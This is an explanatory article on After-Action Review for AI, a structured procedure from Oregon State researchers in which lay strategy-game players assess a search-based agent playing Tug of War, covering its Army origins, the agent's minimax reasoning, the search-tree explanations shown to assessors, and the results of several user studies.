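# After-action review for AI: how lay people assess game-playing agents

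## The game, the agent and the people who judge it

After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) is a structured procedure for judging the decisions of an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions. It is meant for people who know the agent's field but have never studied AI. A research group at Oregon State University developed it from the after-action review (AAR), a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. In an AAR, a team goes over what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) described the first version for AI in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*. The group continued testing the procedure until 2022, using an agent that plays a strategy game.

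The person judging the agent has to decide when to let it act for them. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, imagine a user called Pat, who might be a test pilot deciding when a human should override an AI-powered aeroplane, or someone looking after a grandparent from a distance and deciding whether to follow a system's advice. The system's overall accuracy is of little use to Pat, who has to answer for one particular decision. Pat also has no answer key, because several responses might turn out well and only Pat knows how this aeroplane or this grandparent behaves.

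A game-playing agent's win rate can hide specific weaknesses because it averages over every situation the agent has met. An agent that wins nine games in ten could still play one recognisable kind of position badly, and a person would want to take over there. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), a paper on teams of people and AI agents, starts from the similar observation that bringing an agent into a team takes more than deploying one that performs well.

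In this research, a lay assessor has no training in AI or machine learning but usually knows strategy games. Mai and colleagues recruited 11 students who had taken no AI or machine-learning class and were familiar with real-time strategy games, in which players build up an economy and an army while the clock runs. For their larger study, Khanna and colleagues required at least ten hours' experience of such games and also excluded anyone who had taken an AI class. Their 65 participants had a median age of 24; 49 were men and 44 were students. Requiring experience makes sense because someone who cannot tell a sensible move from a foolish one has no basis for judging the agent's moves. However, it means the results apply to people who know the domain, and much less clearly to the general public.

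### Why the group added a procedure

The group first tried to help such people by showing them explanations of what the agent was doing. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 124 people, none of them computer science students and 78% experienced strategy gamers. The participants watched an agent control a tank in a game much simpler than the one the group used later. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack something in one of four quadrants.

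The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars. A saliency map highlights the parts of the game state that most affect the agent's estimates. To make one, the researchers changed a property of an object, such as its health or size, and measured how much the estimates changed. Reward bars split the agent's predicted future score into types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. One group saw the maps, another saw the bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these accounts to measure each person's mental model, or understanding of how the agent works.

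Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). When the groups were pooled, people who saw the bars, with or without maps, did better than people who did not (p = .012), but the same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = .086).

Describing the agent better did not make people reliable at predicting its next move. Their accuracy varied from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. When the agent made a choice that players found counterintuitive, every group scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

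The agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for hitting its own side, although after training it appeared never to do so unless it had no other option. Eight of the 124 people pointed out this error. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the explanation did expose the problem, but the great majority of people who saw the bars did not report it. The longer journal account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea" because it demanded disproportionate mental effort.

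An earlier study, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2018), looked at what people do without guidance. Penney, Dodge and colleagues gave ten pairs of StarCraft players a 16-minute replay of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and told them that an AI controlled one side, although it was really a human professional. The pairs could pause, rewind and look anywhere on the map, and had to write down every event they thought critical to the outcome.

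The pairs of players missed a lot, including things they cared about. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new resource bases as critical, but only one pair noted all eight times this happened. In nine cases, the researchers could trace a missed base to something else that had drawn the pair's attention, and in eight of these it was units fighting or about to fight. Players also said scouting mattered, but they mostly stopped recording it once the battles began, though it continued throughout the game. Some pairs overlooked a new base a minute and a half in, when there were only 13 objects in the game, so crowded screens don't fully explain the misses.

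The pairs also worked very differently. The quickest finished in under 21 minutes, while the slowest took just over an hour, rewinding again and again. Two pairs used the time controls only to pause and write. When people who work so differently reach different verdicts on an agent, it is hard to know whether they disagree about the agent or simply looked at different things. Mai and colleagues want a fixed procedure because differences in assessors' methods alone can make assessments of the same agent vary widely.

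The group's second reason concerns effort. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a letter looking back over the whole series of studies, that participants were using mental energy both to understand the agent and to devise a way of understanding it. Psychologists call the second kind of effort extraneous load, which also includes hunting for information or working out which part of an explanation matters. This effort takes attention away from the problem itself, so the argument is that giving people a method leaves them more attention for the agent.

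This is a plausible reading of the earlier results, but neither study measured how much effort went into inventing a method. People with both explanations may have had too much to read, and if so, a procedure that adds questions could make things worse. The letter also presents the procedure as a response to a 22-person comparison of two types of explanation, but *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants in that comparison were already using AAR/AI.

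### Tug of War

The tank game gave the agent four options at a time. The group wanted the new procedure to involve longer plans and real trade-offs, so it used the StarCraft II engine to build a game called Tug of War.

Two players compete on a map with a top lane and a bottom lane. Each player has a base, called a nexus, at their end of each lane. A game lasts at most 40 rounds of 30 seconds. A player wins immediately by destroying either enemy nexus. If all four are still standing after round 40, the player who owns the nexus with the lowest health loses.

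Players never command troops. They buy buildings, and every building produces one unit per round for the rest of the game. The units march down their lane and attack whatever enemies they meet, then the nexus if they reach it. There are three types:

| Unit | Cost of its building (minerals) | Health | Effective against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 | Low | Immortals |
| Baneling | 75 | Medium | Marines |
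| Immortal | 200 | High | Banelings |

Minerals are the game's money. Each player starts with 150 and receives 100 more every round. A player can buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 minerals a round and costs more than the one before. Each round, a player may place unit buildings in only one lane.

Suppose a player spends 100 of the first 150 minerals on two marine buildings in the top lane. Two marines will appear there every round, so the 100 minerals produce 20 marines over ten rounds. The next round's income brings the player back to 150 minerals, enough for two baneling buildings in the bottom lane. Each wave from then on contains two marines in the top lane and two banelings in the bottom lane.

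A player who bought nothing in the first round would have 250 minerals in the second and could buy an immortal building. But an opponent could spend the same 250 on five marine buildings over the two rounds, then send five marines a round against each single immortal, in a match-up that favours marines anyway.

Saving for a pylon carries the same risk. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), which contains the fullest description of the game, explains why saving is hard for the opponent to interpret. Both players see all units and buildings, but neither sees the other's unspent minerals. A player could in principle work out the amount from past purchases, but hardly at playing speed. Even then, the savings might be meant for a pylon or for a sudden mass of troops in one lane. Players also choose simultaneously, and the outcomes of fights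 are slightly random.

A single decision is hard to judge. A purchase keeps producing units for many rounds, so its value may not be clear in the next round. A good purchase can also look bad after an unlucky fight or an unexpected response from the opponent.

### How the agent chooses

The number of possible purchases grows quickly with savings. Leaving pylons aside, 150 minerals allow 13 different choices, counting the choice to buy nothing, and 1,000 minerals allow 715. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) give a range of tens to tens of thousands over a whole game. No agent can follow all of them for 40 rounds, so this one considers a small selection and looks only two rounds ahead.

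The agent acts only at decision points, which come at the start of each round, when both players choose what to buy. It receives a summary of the game: the round number, the health of each nexus, its own minerals, both sides' buildings and pylons, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. It then follows four steps to build a search tree, a branching diagram of possible actions, replies and predicted states.

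1. **Rank the actions.** The action ranking function gives every affordable purchase a score, and the agent keeps its own 20 best. It does the same from the opponent's side and keeps the ten best replies.
2. **Predict the states.** For each of the 200 resulting pairs, the transition function predicts what the game will look like one round later. The agent repeats both steps from every predicted state, this time with five purchases of its own and three replies. That gives 3,000 predicted states two rounds ahead.
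3. **Evaluate the last states.** The leaf evaluation function estimates how the game will end from each of these 3,000 "leaves". Any of the four nexuses can decide the game, either by falling or by having the lowest health after round 40, so the function gives eight probabilities that add up to 100%. The agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four that involve enemy nexuses.
4. **Pass the values back.** The agent carries these chances back to the present by a rule called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the agent.

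The last step is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say that saving for a pylon leads to a 90% chance of winning if the opponent also saves, but 40% if the opponent attacks. Buying marines leads to 70% and 60%. Minimax gives saving the value 40% and marines the value 60%, and the agent buys marines, although saving has the better best case. Over two rounds, the value of a purchase *a* in the current state *s* is

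V(a) = min over e of [ max over a′ of [ min over e′ of W(T(T(s, a, e), a′, e′)) ] ]

where *e* is the opponent's reply, *a′* and *e′* are the two sides' choices in the following round, T is the transition function and W is the chance of winning that the leaf evaluation gives. The rule is a cautious simplification of the real game, since it lets the opponent respond to a purchase that an actual opponent would not yet have seen.

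All three functions are learned. The agent played against earlier versions of itself for about two days, after which Lam and colleagues judged it "likely better than most humans with some game experience". Khanna and colleagues explain that one neural network both ranks options and evaluates leaves, while a second, trained on recorded games, makes the predictions. If the first network misjudges a type of purchase, the error can affect the agent's choice twice, when it discards options and when it evaluates the end of a branch.

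The design resembles that of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of its game, so every position in its tree is legal. The Tug of War agent instead has to predict the next state, and it makes only one prediction even though fights are partly random. Its tree can therefore contain states that the game could never produce.

The group chose this kind of agent partly to help assessors. After the tank study, the group suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no model of the game's future for them to learn. The new agent has such a model, and a person who knows the game can read the states in it.

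### Failures and faults

Khanna and colleagues take two terms from software engineering to describe what can go wrong. One is failure, a visible decision by the agent that the assessor judges not good enough. Assessors apply their own standards, so two players can disagree over whether a purchase was a failure. A bad purchase remains a failure even if the agent recovers from it and wins.

A fault, or bug, is an error in the agent's reasoning that may cause a failure, roughly as a disease may cause a symptom. Lam and colleagues found a clear case in which the agent's tree showed one of its own nexuses with almost no health at round 39 and noticeably more at round 40. A nexus cannot heal, so the transition function had made an error that anyone who knows the rules can recognise without understanding neural networks. The leaf evaluation function can also go wrong, for example by forecasting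 a win from a state in which the agent's own nexus has already fallen. Most of its errors will be harder to prove, because a forecast of 70% that should have been 55% does not contradict the rules of the game.

A fault does not always cause a failure. A fault in a branch that the agent was going to reject anyway may never affect a purchase. The agent may also make a good purchase based on a wrong prediction, and an assessor who sees only the purchase will trust the agent in similar situations, where it may not be as lucky. A poor purchase does not show where the reasoning failed: the ranking may have discarded a better option, the transition function may have mispredicted the battle, or the leaf evaluation may have scored the result wrongly. Assessors can find failures by watching the game, but they need to see the tree to locate the fault that caused one.

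## The review procedure, step by step

### The Army's after-action review

Before the 1970s, umpires decided who had won the US Army's training battles. They judged an assault by the attackers' numbers, speed and even noise. Well after the battle ended, the senior umpire lectured the unit on its performance. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) reports that soldiers resented these critiques and often did not believe them, because they were based on the umpires' opinions.

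The Army first needed a better record of the fighting. In 1973 its researchers introduced an exercise in which infantrymen wore numbered helmets and carried rifles with telescopic sights. A soldier scored a hit by reading the number on an opponent's helmet, firing a blank and reporting the number to a controller. This gave units facts to discuss, and in early trials of such systems soldiers began meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened. The Army Research Institute turned these meetings into a method, modeled on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers straight after battles in the Second World War to reconstruct the sequence of events.

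The AAR is a discussion among the people who took part. Its purpose is training, and Army guidance says that soldiers should "discover for themselves" the answers to its questions instead of hearing them from the leader. The leader is usually a trainer from outside the unit who observed the exercise. The leader collects records beforehand, begins by restating the objectives and the mission, and then asks open questions. For each important event, the leader draws out several accounts until the group agrees on the facts. The group discusses causes only after that, and then remedies.

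In a fictional example from Morrison and Meliza, a tank platoon fails to provide covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. The company first establishes that the plan required the first platoon to hold a position from which it could see and fire on the enemy. It then finds that the platoon arrived there late. The company might then decide on better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement. If the discussion had started with who was to blame for the loss, it could easily have stopped at the platoon that did not fire.

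### What is known about its effect on people

The Army used the method for decades without much proof that it worked. *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) called the investigations of its effectiveness "few and anecdotal". Better evidence is now available. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. On average, reviews improved training results by 0.79 standard deviations, more than some of the strongest training methods in an earlier comparison. Objective records of performance made reviews more effective.

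AAR/AI mainly offers structure, and the findings on structure are mixed. Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but the two did about equally well in healthcare, and AAR/AI descends from a healthcare version. Dodge and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as a sign that adaptations of the AAR tend to succeed, but it measured how much people improved after reviews of their own performance. Testing whether a review helps someone judge an agent needs a separate experiment.

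Practice also departs from doctrine. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, examined forty reviews of platoons and companies at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, 34 of them on video. The leaders knew the steps, and some ran excellent sessions, but many others, including some of the most proficient, ended up lecturing. They worked through prepared slides whether or not the material concerned the unit, and some answered their own questions when nobody spoke up. One leader asked whether the unit had taken any detainees, was told it had not, and discussed detainees anyway.

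Salter and Klein describe tendencies but give no counts, partly because a single review often contained both good and bad stretches. They cite an earlier Army study that counted 1,959 comments and 354 questions from leaders in six videotaped reviews. Units participated most where the leader asked the most questions. The best leaders at Fort Polk also let the lowest ranks speak first, because a driver has little to add once the platoon leader has given the official answer.

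### From DEBRIEF to seven steps

Mai and colleagues at Oregon State wanted a method with a logical order and a long record of use. It also had to work during a task, because an assessor may need to judge an agent before the game is over. They considered other ways organisations review their work and chose the AAR as the best fit.

The steps in AAR/AI come from a version of after-action review that instructors in medical training use after simulated cases. The seven steps of that version spell DEBRIEF: define the rules, explain the learning objectives, benchmark performance, review what should have happened, identify what did happen, examine why, and formalize the learning. AAR/AI also has seven steps, but it omits benchmarking and has two "formalize learning" steps, one for individual decisions and one for the whole session.

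Mai and colleagues do not explain why they left benchmarking out, but it is probably because a benchmark requires an agreed standard. Army doctrine provides one, and review leaders are supposed to keep the group's conclusions consistent with it, but lay people assessing a Tug of War agent have no comparable standard.

In the first study, the steps worked as follows:

| Step | Question | Who answers | What the session records |
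|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | Facilitator | Nothing; this is a tutorial |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Facilitator | Nothing; part of the tutorial |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen in the next three rounds? | Assessor | The assessor's expectation |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did happen in those rounds? | Assessor | A short description |
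| 5. Examine why | Why did the rounds go that way? With the agent's explanation in view, why did the agent act as it did? | Assessor | An index card, then spoken reasoning |
| 6. Formalize learning from these decisions | Would you let the agent make these decisions for you? What would you change? Would you let it make this category of decision? | Assessor | The three answers |
| 7. Formalize learning overall | What went well, what did not, and what should change next time? | Assessor | A questionnaire |

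Steps 1 and 2 give every assessor the same starting point. An assessor who thought the agent was trying to kill as many enemy units as possible would misjudge a purchase meant to protect a nexus.

Steps 3 to 6 form the inner loop. The recorded game had 22 decision points and each session was limited to two hours, so the assessors reviewed eight of them, every third one and the last. They had five to seven minutes for each pass through the loop. The tutorial took about 30 minutes, the inner loop about 50 and the final questionnaire about 25, close to the proportions recommended for DEBRIEF.

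Sampling at fixed intervals let everyone see a whole game. An Army leader instead prepares by picking out a few key events. With fixed intervals, the facilitator doesn't have to decide which events matter, but the assessor may spend six minutes on a dull purchase and miss a decisive purchase that falls between two stops.

Step 7 is meant to draw the separate judgements together, but the closing questions that Mai and colleagues list are mostly about the method: whether the process had helped, whether the diagrams had enough detail, and whether the cards were useful. The answers helped the researchers improve the procedure. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would need the last step to be about the agent.

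### The index cards

In step 5, the assessor writes down anything good, bad or interesting about the rounds just played. Army reviewers also use cards, mainly to note personnel and their positions. The researchers took the headings "good", "bad" and "interesting" from shoutcasters, who commentate on professional matches, after seeing how they marked the moves of AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II.

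The "Interesting" heading is useful for observations that the assessor cannot yet judge. A strange purchase in round 6 may make sense by round 12, and an assessor who had to call it good or bad right away might stop thinking about it.

Mai and colleagues wanted assessors to be able to look back at earlier judgements without relying on memory. The cards also make it possible to compare several people's assessments of the same game. Dodge and colleagues add that a developer could publish such records with a system, to document how people had tested it.

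Assessors fill in the card after saying why they think the rounds went as they did, but before they see the agent's explanation. The card therefore records an opinion based on the game alone, so if the explanation changes an assessor's mind, the difference is visible on paper.

### One pass through the inner loop

The following decision, the assessor's answers and all the numbers are invented. At the start of round 10, the enemy has eight marine buildings in the top lane and two baneling buildings in the bottom lane. The agent has three baneling buildings in the top lane and one pylon. Its top nexus is down to 70% health. The agent has 175 minerals and will receive another 175 each round.

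The facilitator pauses the replay and asks the step 3 question: "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" The assessor replies that the agent should add two baneling buildings in the top lane every round, because banelings beat marines.

In an Army review, this step means recalling the plan the commander set out before the exercise. The agent doesn't state a plan, so the assessor's expectation is used instead. In their letter on the whole series of studies, Dodge and colleagues say they wanted assessors to second-guess the agent before seeing its move, because assessors might otherwise passively go along with whatever it did. The group did not test this step separately.

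What the question measures is somewhat unclear, because assessors could read "should" as asking for either a forecast or a recommendation. An assessor who expects the agent to blunder would answer differently depending on the reading. Khanna and colleagues add to the doubt because, in their summary of the procedure, the facilitator, not the assessor, reviews what was supposed to happen.

In step 4, the facilitator plays the three rounds and the assessor describes them. The agent bought nothing in rounds 10 and 11. In round 12, with 525 minerals, it bought two immortal buildings in the bottom lane. Meanwhile, the enemy added more marines in the top lane, and the agent's nexus there fell to 40%. Asking for the facts separately slows the assessor down, which may prevent some of the oversights that the unguided StarCraft players made.

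Step 5 begins with the assessor's own theory. The agent, the assessor suggests, was saving for one big attack in the bottom lane, where immortals would beat the enemy's banelings. The card reads:

- Good: immortals are the right unit against banelings.
- Bad: no help for the top lane in three rounds.
- Interesting: 125 minerals left unspent.

The facilitator now provides the agent's search tree for round 12. In it, the agent estimates a 64% chance of winning with the two immortal buildings and 58% with seven baneling buildings in the top lane. The tree also shows that the agent rates more banelings in the bottom lane as the enemy reply most dangerous to its immortals. The assessor finds this odd because immortals beat banelings and the enemy has been buying marines in the other lane for three rounds.

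The assessor can now investigate whether the agent underrates marines in the top lane. The error could be in the action ranking, if the agent discarded the marine reply before examining it, or in the leaf evaluation, if the agent examined that reply and scored the result too favourably.

The tree covers only the latest of the three decisions, as it did in the first study. It doesn't show why the agent saved its minerals in rounds 10 and 11, and it doesn't support the theory that the agent planned the attack long in advance. In round 10 the agent searched only two rounds ahead, so its tree for that round could not have included a purchase in round 12.

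In step 6, the assessor would not let the agent make these decisions and would have bought banelings in round 10. On the last question, which is about the whole category, the assessor would trust the agent to attack a lane where its units have the advantage, but would take over when massed marines threaten a nexus.

This last answer is the most useful result of the pass because it describes when a person should rely on the agent. It is also the least certain, since it generalises from three rounds. The assessor can check it in the next pass, which starts at round 13. For their second study, Dodge and colleagues kept only the question about changes. That saved time, but assessors no longer had to say at each stop whether they would let the agent decide.

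### Reviewing an agent instead of a unit

Soldiers in an AAR study their own performance and can apply what they learn in the next exercise. In AAR/AI, the assessor learns about an agent, and nobody retrains it when the assessor proposes a change such as buying banelings earlier. The proposal matters because making it requires the assessor to say what a better decision would have been. The review produces a judgement about where to use the agent.

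The assessor also works alone. In an Army review, a gunner can correct the platoon leader's memory, and a disagreement may reveal something neither had noticed. Bliss and colleagues recommend such checks between team members, together with recordings, to prevent false memories. AAR/AI keeps the recording, which settles most questions of fact in a game. But the assessor has no colleague to discuss a different conclusion about the same three rounds. Comparing cards afterwards can show that two assessors disagreed, but by then neither can question the other.

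The greatest difference is at the "why" step. The leader in Morrison and Meliza's example can ask the late platoon what delayed it, and follow up if the answer is vague. The agent cannot take part in such a conversation, so without an explanation, people could only guess at its reasons in step 5. Mai and colleagues therefore made an explanation of the agent's decision a required part of the procedure.

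Soldiers may forget or embellish their reasons, whereas the search tree comes from the calculation that produced the agent's purchase. But if the tree gives a state a 64% chance of winning, it doesn't show the assessor why.

The facilitator's job is also narrower. The usual failing of leaders at Fort Polk was talking too much, and a fixed list of questions leaves less room for that. It also leaves less room for the skill of good Army leaders, who notice a hesitant answer and ask the soldier to explain it, and who drop topics that don't concern the unit. The AAR/AI facilitator asks the same questions at all eight stops, which some participants found repetitive.

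### Was this the first use of AAR in AI?

Khanna and colleagues' description of AAR/AI as "the first use of AAR in AI" is too broad, because the US Army was already using a training game with after-action reviews in 2003. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game, Full Spectrum Command, in which the player leads an infantry company of about 120 computer-controlled soldiers. Each mission has a planning phase, an execution phase and an after-action review.

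During the review, the player and an instructor can replay the mission from any angle. A timeline marks nine kinds of event, such as a casualty or a unit's first contact with the enemy. The player can click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon: its mission, the status of that mission, how the platoon is organised, how many soldiers it has, and how much ammunition is left. The system answers by filling in a prepared sentence with data from its log. A typical answer is that the platoon's mission is to clear a building, which consists of securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building.

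So an AI system was explaining its behaviour inside an after-action review sixteen years before the first AAR/AI paper. Van Lent and colleagues credit Debrief, a 1994 program for simulated fighter pilots, as a forerunner of that system. The program is unrelated to the medical acronym. After a mission, Debrief recalled the situation in which a simulated pilot had made a decision, then changed details of the situation to find out which had been critical. This method comes closer to answering "why" than anything on the five-question menu. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, also describes a tool that lets simulated characters answer questions about their activities, meant to make after-action reviews more meaningful.

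The review in Full Spectrum Command was meant instead to show human commanders how they could have done better. The explanations helped them connect their orders with what the soldiers did, partly so that they would not blame the AI for their own mistakes. The review had no step for judging whether the AI's decisions were good enough to rely on. The system also could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because its programmers had given it the order of the tasks without the reasons.

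An earlier version had also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep commanders focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. They considered it a distraction from the training when players saw faults in the AI, whereas finding such faults is the assessor's task in AAR/AI. The claim to be first therefore holds, at least against these earlier systems, if it refers to a review procedure in which a person assesses an AI agent, but not if it refers to any use of AI explanations in an after-action review.

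## What the assessor sees of the agent's reasoning

At the "why" step of AAR/AI, the assessor sees part of the search tree the agent used to choose its purchase. In their letter on the whole series of studies, Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of a decision. In *Position*, a short paper on how to judge explanations, Dodge and Burnett (2020) describe a complete explanation as the whole truth about how a system works, and a sound one as nothing but the truth.

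The full tree ends in 3,000 predicted states, far more than anyone could read in the few minutes available, so the researchers put only a small part of it in each display. That part comes from the agent's own calculation, except that in the controlled experiment the researchers exaggerated some of the agent's errors to make them easier to notice.

### Following one purchase

In Lam and colleagues' example from round 20 of a game, the display runs left to right and begins with a small picture of the current state. The picture divides each lane into four parts. A shape in each part stands for a type of unit, and its size depends on how many of those units are there. Bars at the edges show the health of each nexus.

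The assessor next sees two purchases, each costing 250 minerals. The agent's best option is to add one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane, and the enemy's reply is to add five marine buildings there. The reply makes sense to a player because marines are effective against immortals. However, the minimax rule selects the reply that would hurt the agent most, which may not be the one the enemy is most likely to make. An assessor who reads this reply as a forecast will think the agent was wrong whenever the enemy does something less damaging.

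The state that the transition function predicts for round 21 appears to the right of this pair. A second pair of purchases leads to the predicted state for round 22, where the branch ends with an estimated 88.8% chance that the agent will win by destroying the enemy's top nexus. The example also shows the branch for the agent's fourth-best purchase, which has an 84.0% chance of a good result, so the assessor can follow both branches and see where they diverge.

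### Eight ways for the game to end

The estimate at the end of a branch consists of the leaf evaluation's eight probabilities, two for each nexus. Each nexus has its own bar in the display, with a red part for its chance of falling and a pink part for its chance of having the lowest health after round 40. With invented numbers, the bars might give these values:

| Nexus | Falls | Has the lowest health after round 40 |
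|---|---|---|
| Enemy, top lane | 52% | 6% |
| Enemy, bottom lane | 9% | 4% |
| Agent, top lane | 5% | 3% |
| Agent, bottom lane | 17% | 4% |

The eight values add up to 100%. The four for the enemy's nexuses add up to the agent's chance of winning, 52 + 6 + 9 + 4 = 71%, and the other 29% is its chance of losing.

The bars also show the assessor how the agent expects to win. Suppose another purchase has the same 71% chance, but 60 of those points come from the enemy's bottom nexus. The two purchases then belong to different plans, and a player can judge which suits the troops on the map.

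The bars are based on the reward bars in the tank experiment, which split a predicted score into types of points. The agent's network estimates each ending separately, so the split is part of the agent's calculation and not an interpretation added later. The group chose this type of network because separate estimates give a fuller explanation than a single score would.

### Three versions of the tree

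The group used a different part of the tree, and a different drawing of it, in each of its three main studies of AAR/AI:

| | Paper tree | Interactive tree | Experiment's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 22, half with a shortened version | 65 |
| Agent's purchases | Best four | Best five, with more on request | Best two, median and worst two of the 20 searched |
| Enemy replies | Four, for the agent's best purchase only | The most damaging one for each purchase | The most damaging one for each purchase |
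| Pictures of states | Buildings in each lane | Units on the map, nexus health and pylons | Units on the map and nexus health |
| Estimate | One number | Outcome bars | Outcome bars, a total and a sentence |
| What the assessor can do | Read it | Add, open and move parts | Pan, zoom and collapse parts |

The paper tree followed one line of play to its end. For the alternatives at each step, it showed only a purchase and a value. Its pictures of states showed the number of buildings, which determines what will appear each round, but not which units had survived or how much damage a nexus had taken. The interactive tree added this information. It could also display several complete "futures" side by side, each with two rounds of purchases and predicted states.

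To make room, the group dropped the enemy's alternative replies from the interactive tree's opening view. The assessor had to add other replies to check that the one under the agent's best purchase was the worst of the four for the agent, which the paper tree had let the assessor confirm directly.

The experiment's tree included poor options as well as good ones. If the best five purchases all have about the same chance of winning, an assessor who sees only those cannot tell whether the decision mattered. The median and the worst two indicate how widely the chances vary. However, no version of the tree showed the purchases that the agent had discarded in its first round of filtering, so the worst two were only the worst of those that remained.

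Lam and colleagues showed the range differently in a version for AI developers, which put a graph of all 20 estimates, in order, before the tree. They found that early decisions were hardly worth examining because most purchases had the same estimated chance of winning.

The group never compared the three designs with the same task and the same kind of participant, so there is no evidence about which part of the tree is best to show. Dodge and Burnett argue that designers generally make too many choices to test each one on users, and that a two-hour session exposes a user to only a few explanations. As well as testing on users, they recommend studying the template, the set of rules that produces an explanation for any decision. Researchers could run a template on thousands of decisions and look for the kinds of cases where its explanations are useless.

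### The same tree, cut short

The interactive tree also let the group test whether predicted states help assessors. A model-based agent predicts future states when it chooses an action, so its explanation can include those predictions. A model-free agent gives each possible action a value and takes the one with the highest, without predicting any states. Its explanation has only the current state, the possible actions and their values. Dodge and colleagues call this kind of explanation a "search stump".

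To compare the two kinds of agent, the study used a single model-based agent and a single recorded game, so all participants judged the same decisions. Eleven participants received the tree with its predicted states, and eleven received the same tree cut off below the agent's first purchases. Two separately trained agents would have made different purchases, and participants might have written more about one simply because it played more strangely.

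This was a fair comparison of two displays, but not of two kinds of agent. The values in the shortened tree still came from a search two rounds deep. A real model-free agent would take its values straight from a network, as the action ranking does, and would sometimes choose a different action. The participants with the shortened tree may therefore have seen better values than a real model-free agent would have produced.

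### Axioms and theorems

Mai and colleagues compare the estimates at the ends of the tree's branches to axioms, which a reader accepts without proof, and the values that minimax derives from those estimates to theorems, which are true if the axioms are.

For example, in the paper tree for round 22, the last decision in a game that the agent lost, the agent gives its best purchase a 16.2% chance of winning and its other three options 11.2%, 8.0% and 7.9%. Four enemy replies to the best purchase would leave the agent with 16.2%, 49.6%, 53.1% or 64.6%, and minimax gives the purchase the lowest of these values. A round later, the agent's best purchase again has the same value as the enemy's most damaging reply, 16.2%.

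An assessor can check all of these comparisons without knowing anything about neural networks. The same figure appears at every level because minimax selects values rather than averaging them. The 16.2% at the top is a copy of the estimate at the end of one branch, and the tree doesn't show why the network produced 16.2% there instead of 40%.

Tracing the figure into the network does not help a player much, because it explains where the percentages come from but doesn't identify the units or the lane that made this state look so bad. The network takes in a state and a possible purchase, and three layers of calculation, shaped by the agent's training games, turn them into the outcome probabilities. At the end of a branch, the agent uses the figures for the best purchase available there.

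The comparison with mathematics leaves out some assumptions an assessor has to accept. The 16.2% is reliable only if the transition function predicts the battles correctly and the enemy has no stronger reply outside the ten the agent considered.

Some of these assumptions are easier to test than others. The assessor can check whether a predicted state breaks the rules of the game and whether the replay matches it, although the replay is a fair test only if both sides made the purchases in that branch. The assessor can't see the purchases that the agent discarded, so has to think of them unaided. An estimated 16% chance of winning is the hardest to test, because either a win or a loss in a single game is compatible with it.

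Participants differed in how readily they accepted the estimates. One person in the first study supposed that the agent had chosen certain purchases because they scored higher, and didn't question the scores. Another wanted to know how the agent had calculated them. The two sharpest critics both had experience with strategy games. One of them noticed that the agent valued a baneling above a marine and thought there was "clearly a better answer". Expertise may make people less willing to accept the estimates without question, but a study of 11 people can only suggest this. Mai and colleagues add that people who have to answer for relying on an agent may need some way to trace its estimates to their source.

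### What people asked to see

In the first study, seven of the 11 participants were happy with the width of the paper tree, three wanted a wider one and one wanted a narrower one. The participant who criticised the baneling estimate asked for "all the possible actions and all possible outcomes", and doubted that the four purchases on the page were the best four. Another asked to see the purchase with the least chance of winning next to the one with the greatest, and wanted to know how many minerals each side would have. The researchers added an estimate of the minerals to the interactive tree.

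Some people in the second study wanted to know why the agent had left minerals unspent. One pointed out that by round 36 of 40 there was no reason to save for a pylon. This is a sensible objection for a player to make, but it is hard to answer from the tree, because the agent treats a purchase as a list of quantities and has no category for purchases that use up its money.

There can also be many such purchases. Excluding pylons, 48 of the 715 choices open to a player with 1,000 minerals use exactly that amount. To find out why the agent rejected all 48, an assessor would have to examine them as a group, and the agent may have discarded many before the search.

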